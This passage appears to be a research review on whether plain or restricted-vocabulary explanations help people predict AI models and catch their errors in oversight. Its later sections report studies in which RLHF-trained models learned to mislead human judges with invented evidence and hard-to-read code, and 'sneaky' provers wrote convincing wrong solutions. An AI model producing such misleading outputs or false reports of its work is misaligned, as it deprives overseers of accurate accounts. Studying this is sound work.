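*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that a small explanation helps people predict a model. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people and two models that estimated apartment prices in New York. One model used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Their rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw how the model calculated a price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the result.

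In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

The short explanation in this study was also complete, because the model used only two facts. Showing people only the two largest weights of an eight-fact model would be just as brief but would leave out part of the calculation. The study did not test partial explanations like this, although they are closer to what an AI system gives when it summarises something complicated in a few easy words. People did not follow the simple model's predictions more closely, and seeing the weights made them worse at correcting one of its large errors.

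Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested longer lists of concepts on 125 people. Participants looked at photographs of places and ticked the concepts they could see, such as a bed or a lamp. A computer used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and the highest score counted as the participant's prediction of the model's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

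| Explanation | Median seconds per photo | Concepts present that people found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0% |

People spent nearly half a minute less per photo with the shortest list than with the longest, but their predictions were hardly better. People with 32 concepts missed more of them, though each miss may have mattered less. Participants predicting apartment prices could read the number of bathrooms off the screen, but here they had to find each concept in the photo themselves, and their mistakes carried over into the prediction.

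Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That limit mostly reflects participants' stated preferences. Eighty-two percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred 64. Participants made predictions with at most 32 concepts, and did about as well with 32 as with 8.

### Understanding why

People can also predict a model correctly without knowing how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by a very simple rule. Each line had a short stretch with either a peak, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B. A coloured overlay marked this stretch, but people had to work out the rule from 20 practice lines with feedback.

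When the overlay was completely accurate, the 51 people who saw it predicted 69 percent of the test lines correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Twenty-three of them got at least 16 out of 20 right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have known the rule but found it hard to put into words. Even so, "a peak means A and a valley means B" uses only easy words, and most participants never worked it out from an overlay that showed only where to look.

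Single words can have the same problem. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people who saw only the words a model used to spot fake reviews made up their own explanations, which were often wrong. When the researchers added descriptions of broader language patterns, eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead of guessing from single words. But they tended to accept the explanations that fitted what they already believed, so the descriptions may not have corrected every mistake.

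Explanations in full sentences do not necessarily make a language model easier to predict either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The study did not restrict vocabulary. If easier words raise confidence further, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy could widen.

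Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottleneck models with people performing a task. Koh and colleagues had found that correcting wrong concept scores greatly improved a model's accuracy, but they had automated the corrections. Furby and colleagues had 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnose ten photographs using a model with 22 concepts. The doctors changed the concept scores 93 times, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

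The result suggests that the model did not weight the concepts as the doctors expected, although some of the changes were small and some doctors were only exploring. A doctor and a model can both identify *scale* on a patch of skin but give it different weight. A shared vocabulary does not remove this difference, though trying out different scores may reveal it.

The same researchers had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for those who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 percent. The improvement across both models was barely significant (p = 0.042) and was one of several comparisons, so it may not hold up. Letting players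 change the scores did not significantly improve accuracy.

People generally changed fewer scores as the sessions went on, apparently because they had learned how the model responded. This slightly supports the idea that readers can learn a fixed list once and then use it easily. But the study covered only 10 photographs or 15 games, far fewer than a doctor would need to get used to a system.

### Describing what happens inside a language model

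Ordinary language models have no built-in list of concepts, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that appear with particular kinds of text, and have another model describe each one. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a controlled language for these descriptions. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means any time of day followed by exactly "p.m."

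Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. On nine of the 12 features, they did as well or better with the controlled language as with ordinary English. One expert who read an ordinary English description of the "p.m." feature took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Everyone who read the controlled version included it.

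The controlled descriptions also make it easier for a researcher to see when two features do the same thing, because they are more consistent. Boggust and colleagues had each method describe the same feature several times from different samples of text. Two methods that used ordinary English gave identical descriptions 12.2 percent and zero percent of the time. The controlled language did so 33.6 percent of the time, though its descriptions still differed in about two thirds of cases.

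Some descriptions were too short. One feature responded most strongly to days of the week in full sentences, but the controlled description mentioned only days of the week, so many participants just wrote words like "Monday". Another feature responded to famous musicians' names, but its description was *musician*, so a reader would wrongly expect it to respond to "guitarist" as well.

The experiment was small, and Boggust and colleagues chose features that both kinds of description captured accurately. Unlike Basic English, their language controls the form of a description much more than its vocabulary, since writers can fill its slots with any English words. The results are therefore better evidence for a fixed format than for a short word list.

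Because tests on people are slow, researchers often use a language model in place of human readers. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions from written descriptions of features, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3 percent of the time. In the study of GPT-4's explanations, however, a language model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60 percent of the time. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to test concept explanations but notes that they do not replace human studies. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model may make its prediction without using the explanation.

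Language models are especially poor substitutes for human readers when testing a small vocabulary. A model can already process the word *fibrosis*, so replacing it with *scarring* would make little difference.

### When the list has no word for it

A method that explains a model with a fixed list of labels has to choose one, even when none fits. Ramaswamy and colleagues used such a method to label 123 neurons, the small computing units inside a model, in a model that recognises scenes. The method compares each neuron's activity with a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects, and picks the object that matches best. Two different collections produced very different labels for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled *pool table* with one collection and *horse* with the other.

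The collections differed in their photographs as well as their labels, so missing words were not the only possible cause. Either way, someone who saw only *horse* would have no reason to suspect the label was unreliable. A writer of Basic English who lacks a word can combine others into a phrase, but this method gave each neuron a single label.

A label can also be plausible without being the model's reason. In the same paper, one method explained a scene model's recognition of *bathroom* by concepts such as *toilet* and *shower*. But a simple program trained to recognise these concepts was worse at finding toilets, and much worse at finding showers, than the scene model was at recognising bathrooms. The scene model may therefore have relied on something else common in bathrooms, such as tiles.

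People who check a neuron's description can easily miss where it fails. Earlier human studies only checked whether the description matched the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well it matched across all inputs. Carefully choosing which images to show people made this about 30 times cheaper than choosing them at random.

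### What a shorter list costs

A strict concept bottleneck can't use information outside its list of concepts, so it loses accuracy when the list is too short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured this with models that identify bird species from photographs. With only 22 concepts, a strict model identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. Another model, which had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers it could use without restriction, identified 73.3 percent correctly.

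Most participants in Ramaswamy's study wanted no more than 32 concepts, but 22 were far too few for a strict model to identify birds well. One compromise is to keep a long list and show only the concepts that matter most for each prediction. *ConSim* did this with lists of up to 500 concepts. Each explanation is then short, but readers still have to learn many terms over time, and the omitted concepts may together affect the prediction.

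Information outside the named concepts can also affect the output when there are no extra numbers. Researchers call this *leakage*. It can happen because the scores are not simply yes or no. Suppose the knee program gives bone spurs a score of 0.9 when it also detects hardened bone, which is not on its list, and 0.7 when it doesn't. A doctor would read both scores as "bone spurs present". But the grade is 0.4 higher with the first score, and hardened bone does not appear in the explanation.

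*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a way to measure leakage:

leakage = model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

For example, if perfect knowledge of the listed concepts would be enough to identify at most 60 percent of birds and the model identifies 70 percent, the other ten points are leakage, since they must come from something the list doesn't cover. If the model identifies less than 60 percent, leakage counts as zero.

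Even accurate concept scores may not mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For example, a score for wing colour could be right most of the time without depending on the wing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes that the design creates a bottleneck at all.

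*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions two remedies. Developers can train the two parts of the model separately, so that they cannot learn to pass extra information through the concept scores, or they can round each score to 0 or 1. Both make the explanation more faithful, but they also remove information that the model needs if its list of concepts is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should accept some leakage. In the bird experiment, the model with 500 unnamed numbers recognised the named concepts about as well as the strict model did. After special training, it also used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most important inputs, about as many as two strict models shared with each other. An incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain how to identify a bird anyway, so on this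 view a partial explanation from the more accurate model is better.

This is a good argument if accuracy matters most. But a strict model's short list can still fully explain how that model reached its answer, even a wrong one. With the other model, a user who sees 22 concepts can't tell whether those concepts or the 500 unnamed numbers decided a particular case. Showing the user the most important inputs doesn't settle this, because hundreds of small influences can add up.

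Unnamed information can also make a correction backfire. Suppose the knee program often misses bone spurs, but an unnamed number makes up for this by adding 2 to the grade. For a patient with bone spurs and a normal joint space, the program gives the right grade for the wrong reason:

2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 2 = 2

A doctor notices the spurs and correctly changes their score from 0 to 1:

2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 = 4

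The grade is now wrong because the program has counted the same spurs twice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that accurate corrections can make predictions worse on average, even in models that come as close as you like to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. In their experiments, less complete lists were associated with more harm. The special training helped when someone corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only a few, as a busy doctor would. Verghese and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also penalising the model in training whenever an additional correction increased its error.

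In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose adding words instead of limiting them. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for some of what a model has learned. In a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. Both words stood for ideas people already had. A word for something only the machine had learned would be more useful in an explanation, but people would have to learn the idea as well as the word.

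## Whether easy explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

Someone who has to approve an AI system's work needs to know whether a particular answer is right, or whether the system did what it reports. She rarely needs to predict what it would do in other cases. According to the fourth view, an explanation helps with oversight only if it makes a wrong answer easier to detect.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

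*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's advice. In its main example, an AI system says there is a way through a maze. To check that answer without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself. If the system also draws its route, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

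Highlighting an easy passage as an explanation can help a reader check some of an AI system's answers but not others. Suppose a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. Now suppose the system classes a film review as favourable and highlights some praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader would have to read the rest of the review to find that out.

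Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier tests, looking for cases where a person with an AI adviser did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 tests, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, and the pair did not beat both. In three more, the pair beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the pair beat both.

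Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so their list illustrates their theory better than it tests it. The 21 failures include the apartment-price experiment, in which seeing how a small model worked helped people predict the model's prices but did not help them judge those prices.

Their claim that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision is more debatable. If the line leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter how the system found it, and the same is true of a mathematical proof. But when an agent reports that it ran all the tests, faithfulness matters because the reader has to judge what the agent did. A good report would tell the reader where to look in the test log and what number to expect there.

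Defenders of plain language can answer that nobody can check what they cannot follow. A reader who doesn't know what a "regression suite" is will not get far with the log either. Fok and Weld would agree, since an explanation that costs too much effort to use is no help on their theory. They borrow a list of conditions from two psychologists, Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, for when one member of a group can show the others that an answer is correct:

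- the group shares a system of words or mathematics;
- it has enough information to solve the problem;
- the members who could not solve it know enough to recognise a solution;
- the member who did solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show them.

A small vocabulary of common words could help meet the first condition, but not the others. Two engineers can meet the first condition just as well with technical terms they both know.

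### What checking costs

If checking an AI system's answer is too much trouble, people may skip it and trust the system. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to lose by being wrong. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online.

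Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

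In the first experiment, the line made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in 50 by 50 mazes it clearly reduced overreliance. The theory predicts this, at least for the smallest and largest mazes, because the line saves a great deal of searching in a large maze but none in a small one that someone can solve at a glance.

The second experiment is more relevant to small vocabularies because some people got written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of the line. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, on both medium and large mazes. In a further analysis, they did no better than people who had no explanation.

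Those directions used only four words, *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*, all of which are on Ogden's list. Any reader would have passed a comprehension test on them. The hard part was keeping one's place in a long string of words while tracing each step on the maze, and a simpler vocabulary could not have made that easier. An agent's report can also be easy to read without making the agent's work easier to check. If an agent changes 40 files and reports, "I made changes in many of the files and they are all good now," its supervisor still has to check every file.

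In the third experiment, 15 people saw a version in which the line turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The group was very small, and each person saw only about three mistakes, but the result suggests that overreliance is not a fixed habit and that people reject an answer when they can see it is wrong. In the fourth experiment, with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent.

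Mazes are a favourable test of this approach. The researchers knew where each wrong route crossed a wall, so they could colour that spot. An AI system can't point out a mistake it hasn't detected, and one that has learned to hide its mistakes won't point them out. Checking a route through a maze also takes no background knowledge, whereas a reader of a medical or software report may not know enough to recognise a mistake.

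### Explanations that make people accept more

In several earlier experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe work in which even explanations written by humans had this effect. The people and the AI were about equally accurate, and on the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without AI help. Fok and Weld cite a study in which having an explanation raised people's trust regardless of its quality.

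GPT-4's explanations of its own answers likewise raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. But people who got the tedious written maze directions did not overrely on the AI more than people who got only a suggested exit.

Researchers have tried to make people think harder, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also of right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose the version users preferred would have picked a worse one.

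### Easy text and confidence

None of those experiments varied how hard the words were. Psychologists who study popular science have done this, mostly in studies without AI. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read short arguments for invented medical claims. The difficult versions were full of technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words, much as a translation into Basic English would.

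The easy arguments persuaded people more, and those who read them were more confident in their own judgement and less inclined to ask an expert. The researchers call this the *easiness effect* and later described it as medium to large. They think people are less aware of how complicated a subject is when there is no jargon to remind them.

The same group then tested real articles in *When science becomes too easy*. According to Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, 73 people with no medical training read two technical and two popular articles about health claims, such as whether ginger helps aching muscles. The popular ones came from the mainstream press, including the German tabloid *Bild*, according to The Psychologist. Readers agreed more with the popular articles and were less likely to say they needed an expert. The Chemistry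 World article was sceptical because the sample was small, the effect was moderate and researchers have been unable to repeat many other psychology results. Tabloid articles also differ from technical digests in much more than vocabulary.

A larger, preregistered study supports some of that scepticism. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, had 1,467 lay readers each read four short summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific the writing was. Easy writing had no effect on how trustworthy readers found the text or its author, while a more scientific style made both seem more trustworthy. This counts against the idea that people automatically believe what is easy to read. It is only a partial failure to replicate, though, because the study measured trust, while the earlier experiments also measured whether people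 felt able to judge a claim without help.

In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated videos that summarised studies in either plain or scientific language. Viewers found the plain videos more credible and felt more confident that they could evaluate the research, but they were no more ready to make decisions without further information. Some participants first watched a video designed to protect them against these effects, but it made no difference.

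Easy text fairly reliably makes people more confident in their own judgement. It may also make them trust the author more or stop looking for other opinions, but this is less certain.

Readers' existing beliefs may matter too. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports a smaller experiment on 43 students, chosen because they were convinced that human activity causes climate change. Easy wording affected their judgement of a claim only when the claim fitted that belief. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for oversight. Someone who gives an agent a routine job generally expects it to go well, so "I ran all the tests and they passed" matches what she already believed, and plain wording would make it more persuasive. A plainly worded report of failure would probably get a closer look.

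Extra confidence is sometimes justified. In Google's trial, readers of the simplified texts were more confident and also answered more questions correctly. Most of the experiments on easy science texts measured how much people agreed with a claim but didn't test whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

The most relevant exception comes from a study that Salzmann and colleagues describe, in which laypeople read plausible but false scientific claims in easy or difficult wording. Some of the texts had a label saying that independent fact-checkers disputed them. The labels lowered agreement and made people more inclined to consult an expert, but the easy texts were more persuasive than the difficult ones with or without a label. This is close to a test of whether plain or technical language better helps readers catch planted errors, and plain language did worse. But the readers had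 nothing to check the claims against, and no true claims to accept. A supervisor who reads a test log is better placed to catch a false claim.

### Accepting more right answers and more wrong ones

Suppose an AI agent completes 100 jobs, 80 of them correctly. A supervisor reads a report on each job and either accepts the work or sends it back. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of report. The comprehension score comes from questions about what the reports state.

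| | Technical report | Plain report | Plain report with a test log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Right jobs accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong jobs accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Mistakes caught | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 78 | 88 |

When the supervisor reads the plain report instead of the technical one, she accepts 90 percent of the right jobs, up from 75 percent, and 70 percent of the wrong ones, up from 40 percent. She therefore catches half as many mistakes, even though her comprehension score rises by 20 points. She also makes more correct decisions overall, because most of the jobs were right and she accepts more of both kinds. But she would make even more correct decisions, 80 out of 100, if she accepted every job without reading a word.

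Whether the plain report is an improvement depends on what a mistake costs. It saves 12 needless rejections and lets through six more mistakes, so it pays only if a missed mistake costs less than two needless rejections. If a missed mistake costs as much as ten, the totals are:

technical report: 8 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 100

plain report: 14 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 148

The comprehension test doesn't detect this because it marks answers against the agent's report. If an agent falsely writes that it ran all the tests, a supervisor who believes it and answers "all of them" to "How many of the tests did the agent run?" gets full marks. The supervisors in the last two columns have the same comprehension score, although one catches six mistakes and the other catches 16.

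### Training a model to win approval

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people give good ratings to wrong answers that look right, the language model can learn to produce more of them.

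Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They trained the first model in two ways, on judgements of the question-answering task and on general preferences from a website where users vote between chatbots' answers.

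The table shows the percentage of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training had barely improved the models at the tasks themselves. After it, people approved more than half of the wrong answers to the questions, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

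The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. People therefore had to rely on the model's arguments. Before training, these sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made mistakes easier to spot. Afterwards, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One reader approved a wrong answer backed by made-up figures, commenting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

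With the programs the opposite happened. Training made the wrong ones harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. When a program was well organised, people could find the faulty part by reading it. When it was not, they fell back on a few simple tests, which the trained model's programs often passed. (For this task Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people checked programs in much that way.)

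Clarity therefore helped people catch mistakes in the programs, but it may have made mistakes in the arguments harder to catch. The difference is due to what people could check. Someone reading a clear program has the faulty line on the screen. If people don't have time to read the passage an argument is about, a clear argument can keep them from noticing that the passage doesn't support it.

These were small models by today's standards, and nobody asked them to use simple words. But a developer who trains a model on users' ratings of how clear its explanations are would reward explanations that seem easy to understand, whether or not they are true. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. The answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

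### Training a model to be easy to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI this way to solve school mathematics problems. It became very good at them, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

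The researchers then tried to keep the solutions checkable by training two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a model about a thousandth of its size, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds, and the process repeats. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, while the verifier gets steadily better at rejecting convincing but wrong solutions.

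Kirchner and colleagues tested the result on 75 people, who made 15,983 judgements with the same 45-second limit and no calculators or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged solutions from the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model.

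This is better evidence on oversight than any comprehension score, because it measures how often people correctly judged whether a solution was right. It also shows that legibility can matter a great deal, since unintelligible solutions made people worse at judging. But the training only returned people's accuracy to its starting level. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

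In a pilot study, ten people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which became subtler with each round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain part of the decline.

Some of the solutions use simple words but are still wrong. One problem was to work out how many trees a man must cut down to burn five logs a day from the start of November to the end of February. A sneaky solution that the verifier scored highly gave November 11 days and arrived at 17 trees, when the right answer is eight. Its words are all easy, and its mistake is also easy to catch, because anyone can check the number of days against a calendar.

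When the researchers used a verifier ten times smaller, the prover's output was much less useful. Asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover generated an offer to "define some useful concepts to help better understand" other concepts, repeated this in various forms, and gave the answer in dollars. A verifier that is too weak can reward text that merely sounds like an explanation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were usually right but hard for people to judge.

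Choosing the verifier is a little like choosing a word list, because both are substitutes for the reader. Ogden's list stays the same whatever readers have trouble with, while the verifier learns from wrong solutions it has accepted. But it is still a substitute, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people. They used only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. They needed those answers to decide which solutions to reward the prover for, and much of the work that people give to agents has no answer key.

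They suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second could turn the solution into something people can check. This might avoid the legibility tax. It would suit mathematics, where a valid proof is enough no matter how the first model reached the answer. An agent's report on its own work would also have to match what the agent did, and a verifier that reads only the report cannot tell whether the agent ran the tests.

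## A trial that would answer the question

Nobody seems to have limited an AI system's explanations to a word list and then counted the mistakes that readers caught. Such a trial would not be hard to design, but it would be harder to get people with the four views to accept the result, because each side can blame a disappointing result on a badly written text, as Olsen and Johnson did with Duffy and U'Ren's short sentences. Each side should therefore approve the version it favours before any reader sees it, and write down what result would count against its view.

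### Five versions of one report

The researchers would collect an AI agent's reports on real jobs, such as fixing a program or adding up a set of accounts, along with a log of what the agent did. They would prepare each report in five versions. In the example below, *regression tests* check that a change to a program has not broken something that used to work, and a *timeout* happens when a program stops waiting for a reply.

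| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I merged the patch. The regression suite executed 218 of 430 tests. A timeout occurred. |
| Free simplification | I added the fix, but I ran only 218 of the 430 tests that check for new faults, because one step took too long. |
| Fixed list | I put the change in place. I did 218 of the 430 tests of the old parts. An answer did not come in the time fixed. |
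| Fixed list, terms defined once | I put the change in place. I did 218 of the 430 regression tests (tests that the old parts are still working). There was a timeout (an answer did not come in the time fixed). |
| Better organisation | The regression suite executed only 218 of 430 tests because a timeout occurred. I merged the patch despite this. |

The fixed list is Ogden's 850 words plus numbers, which he allowed as extras. Comparing it with the free simplification tests his view, since both versions use easy words but only one has a limit. The version with defined terms shows how much of any harm comes from losing those terms. The reorganised version keeps nearly all the original's words, so comparing it with the original tests the view that organisation matters most. Comparing the free simplification with the original repeats the comparison made in earlier trials, which gives a benchmark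 for the other comparisons.

Flesch demanded a test on readers, and any sound trial would include one. The researchers could also calculate each version's reading grade level and check whether the grades rank the versions in the same order as the readers' results. To test the fourth view, that readers need a way to check an explanation, they would supply the log with only half of the reports each reader gets.

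### Keeping a model to the list

The simplest method is to tell the model which words to use. *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*, a page on a personal website, reports that by 2026 people had turned the rules of Simplified Technical English into instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

Instructing a model to use a very small vocabulary works poorly. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) told several models to rewrite Wikipedia articles using only beginners' English. In GPT-5.2's versions, 45.1 percent of the content words were at that level, up from 20.2 percent in the originals. The test was hard because the models were given the name of the level but not its word list, and they worked without step-by-step reasoning.

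Newer models probably do better. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) lists 493 failures for GPT-5.2 and 58 for GPT-5.5 on a rule against using a particular letter. In most of these failures, the model said the task was impossible and used the letter while explaining why.

A second method adds an ordinary computer program that compares every word with the list and sends the text back until the model has replaced the unlisted ones. Models have been bad at doing this check themselves. *SPECIALEX* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) asked 14 models to pick out the words in a text that were above a given level, and even the best got the full list right only 4 percent of the time. Those models are now old, but a program that looks words up takes little computing and does not miss any unlisted words. It can still pass a listed word used in an unlisted sense,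 such as *train* for teaching a model.

The third method is to block unlisted words as the model writes, by setting their probability to zero at each step. *SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared this with checking and rewriting, using stories that Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote for lower-intermediate learners of English. After five rounds of rewriting, 0.64 percent of the words were off the list. With blocking, 6.71 percent were, so the software evidently missed some. Human judges also rated the grammar of the blocked stories lower.

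The comparison is slightly biased against blocking, because the same software also forced the model to include particular words, which may have made the grammar worse. Rewriting also worked less well with other models, where 4 to 6 percent of the words in the text were still not on the list at slightly higher levels. A storyteller who lacks a word can change the plot, an option the writer of a report doesn't have.

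Blocking did better in a study of the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five obvious clues. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Google model obeyed the rules in 91.2 percent of its descriptions when it was only instructed to, and in 96.4 or 98.5 percent with blocking, depending on the kind. Another model was more likely to guess the word from descriptions written with the more flexible kind of blocking than from those written with instruction alone. However, the study banned only five words per description, which is very different from allowing only 850.

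A gentler form of blocking makes hard words less likely but doesn't rule them out. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, tested it on a chatbot for learners of Japanese. When the chatbot was given only instructions, learners could understand 39.4 percent of its replies, and it drifted back towards adult Japanese as the conversation went on. When hard words were made less likely, they understood 83.3 percent, but only six learners took part.

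### What the limit does to accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the answer is still allowed and the model's reasoning up to that point is the same. Blocking removes some of the alternatives and shares out their probability among the rest:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of everything still allowed

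(For a text of many words, the division happens at every word.) The proof is less reassuring for a word list than it sounds, because there are many accurate ways to write a sentence and the list may exclude most of them. Suppose a model would describe a result accurately 90 times in 100, using *standard deviation* in 80 of them and only listed words in ten. The other ten times, it would write something inaccurate in listed words. Blocking the term leaves ten accurate sentences and ten inaccurate ones:

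10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50 percent accurate

Each remaining sentence is now five times as likely as before, but accuracy has fallen from 90 to 50 percent.

A limit can also disturb the model's reasoning. In an example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer, in a fixed computer format. It gave 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a free draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Neither team tested word lists, but letting the model work out what to say before limiting how it can say it should help there too. The trial would do this anyway, because the model would be rewriting a finished report.

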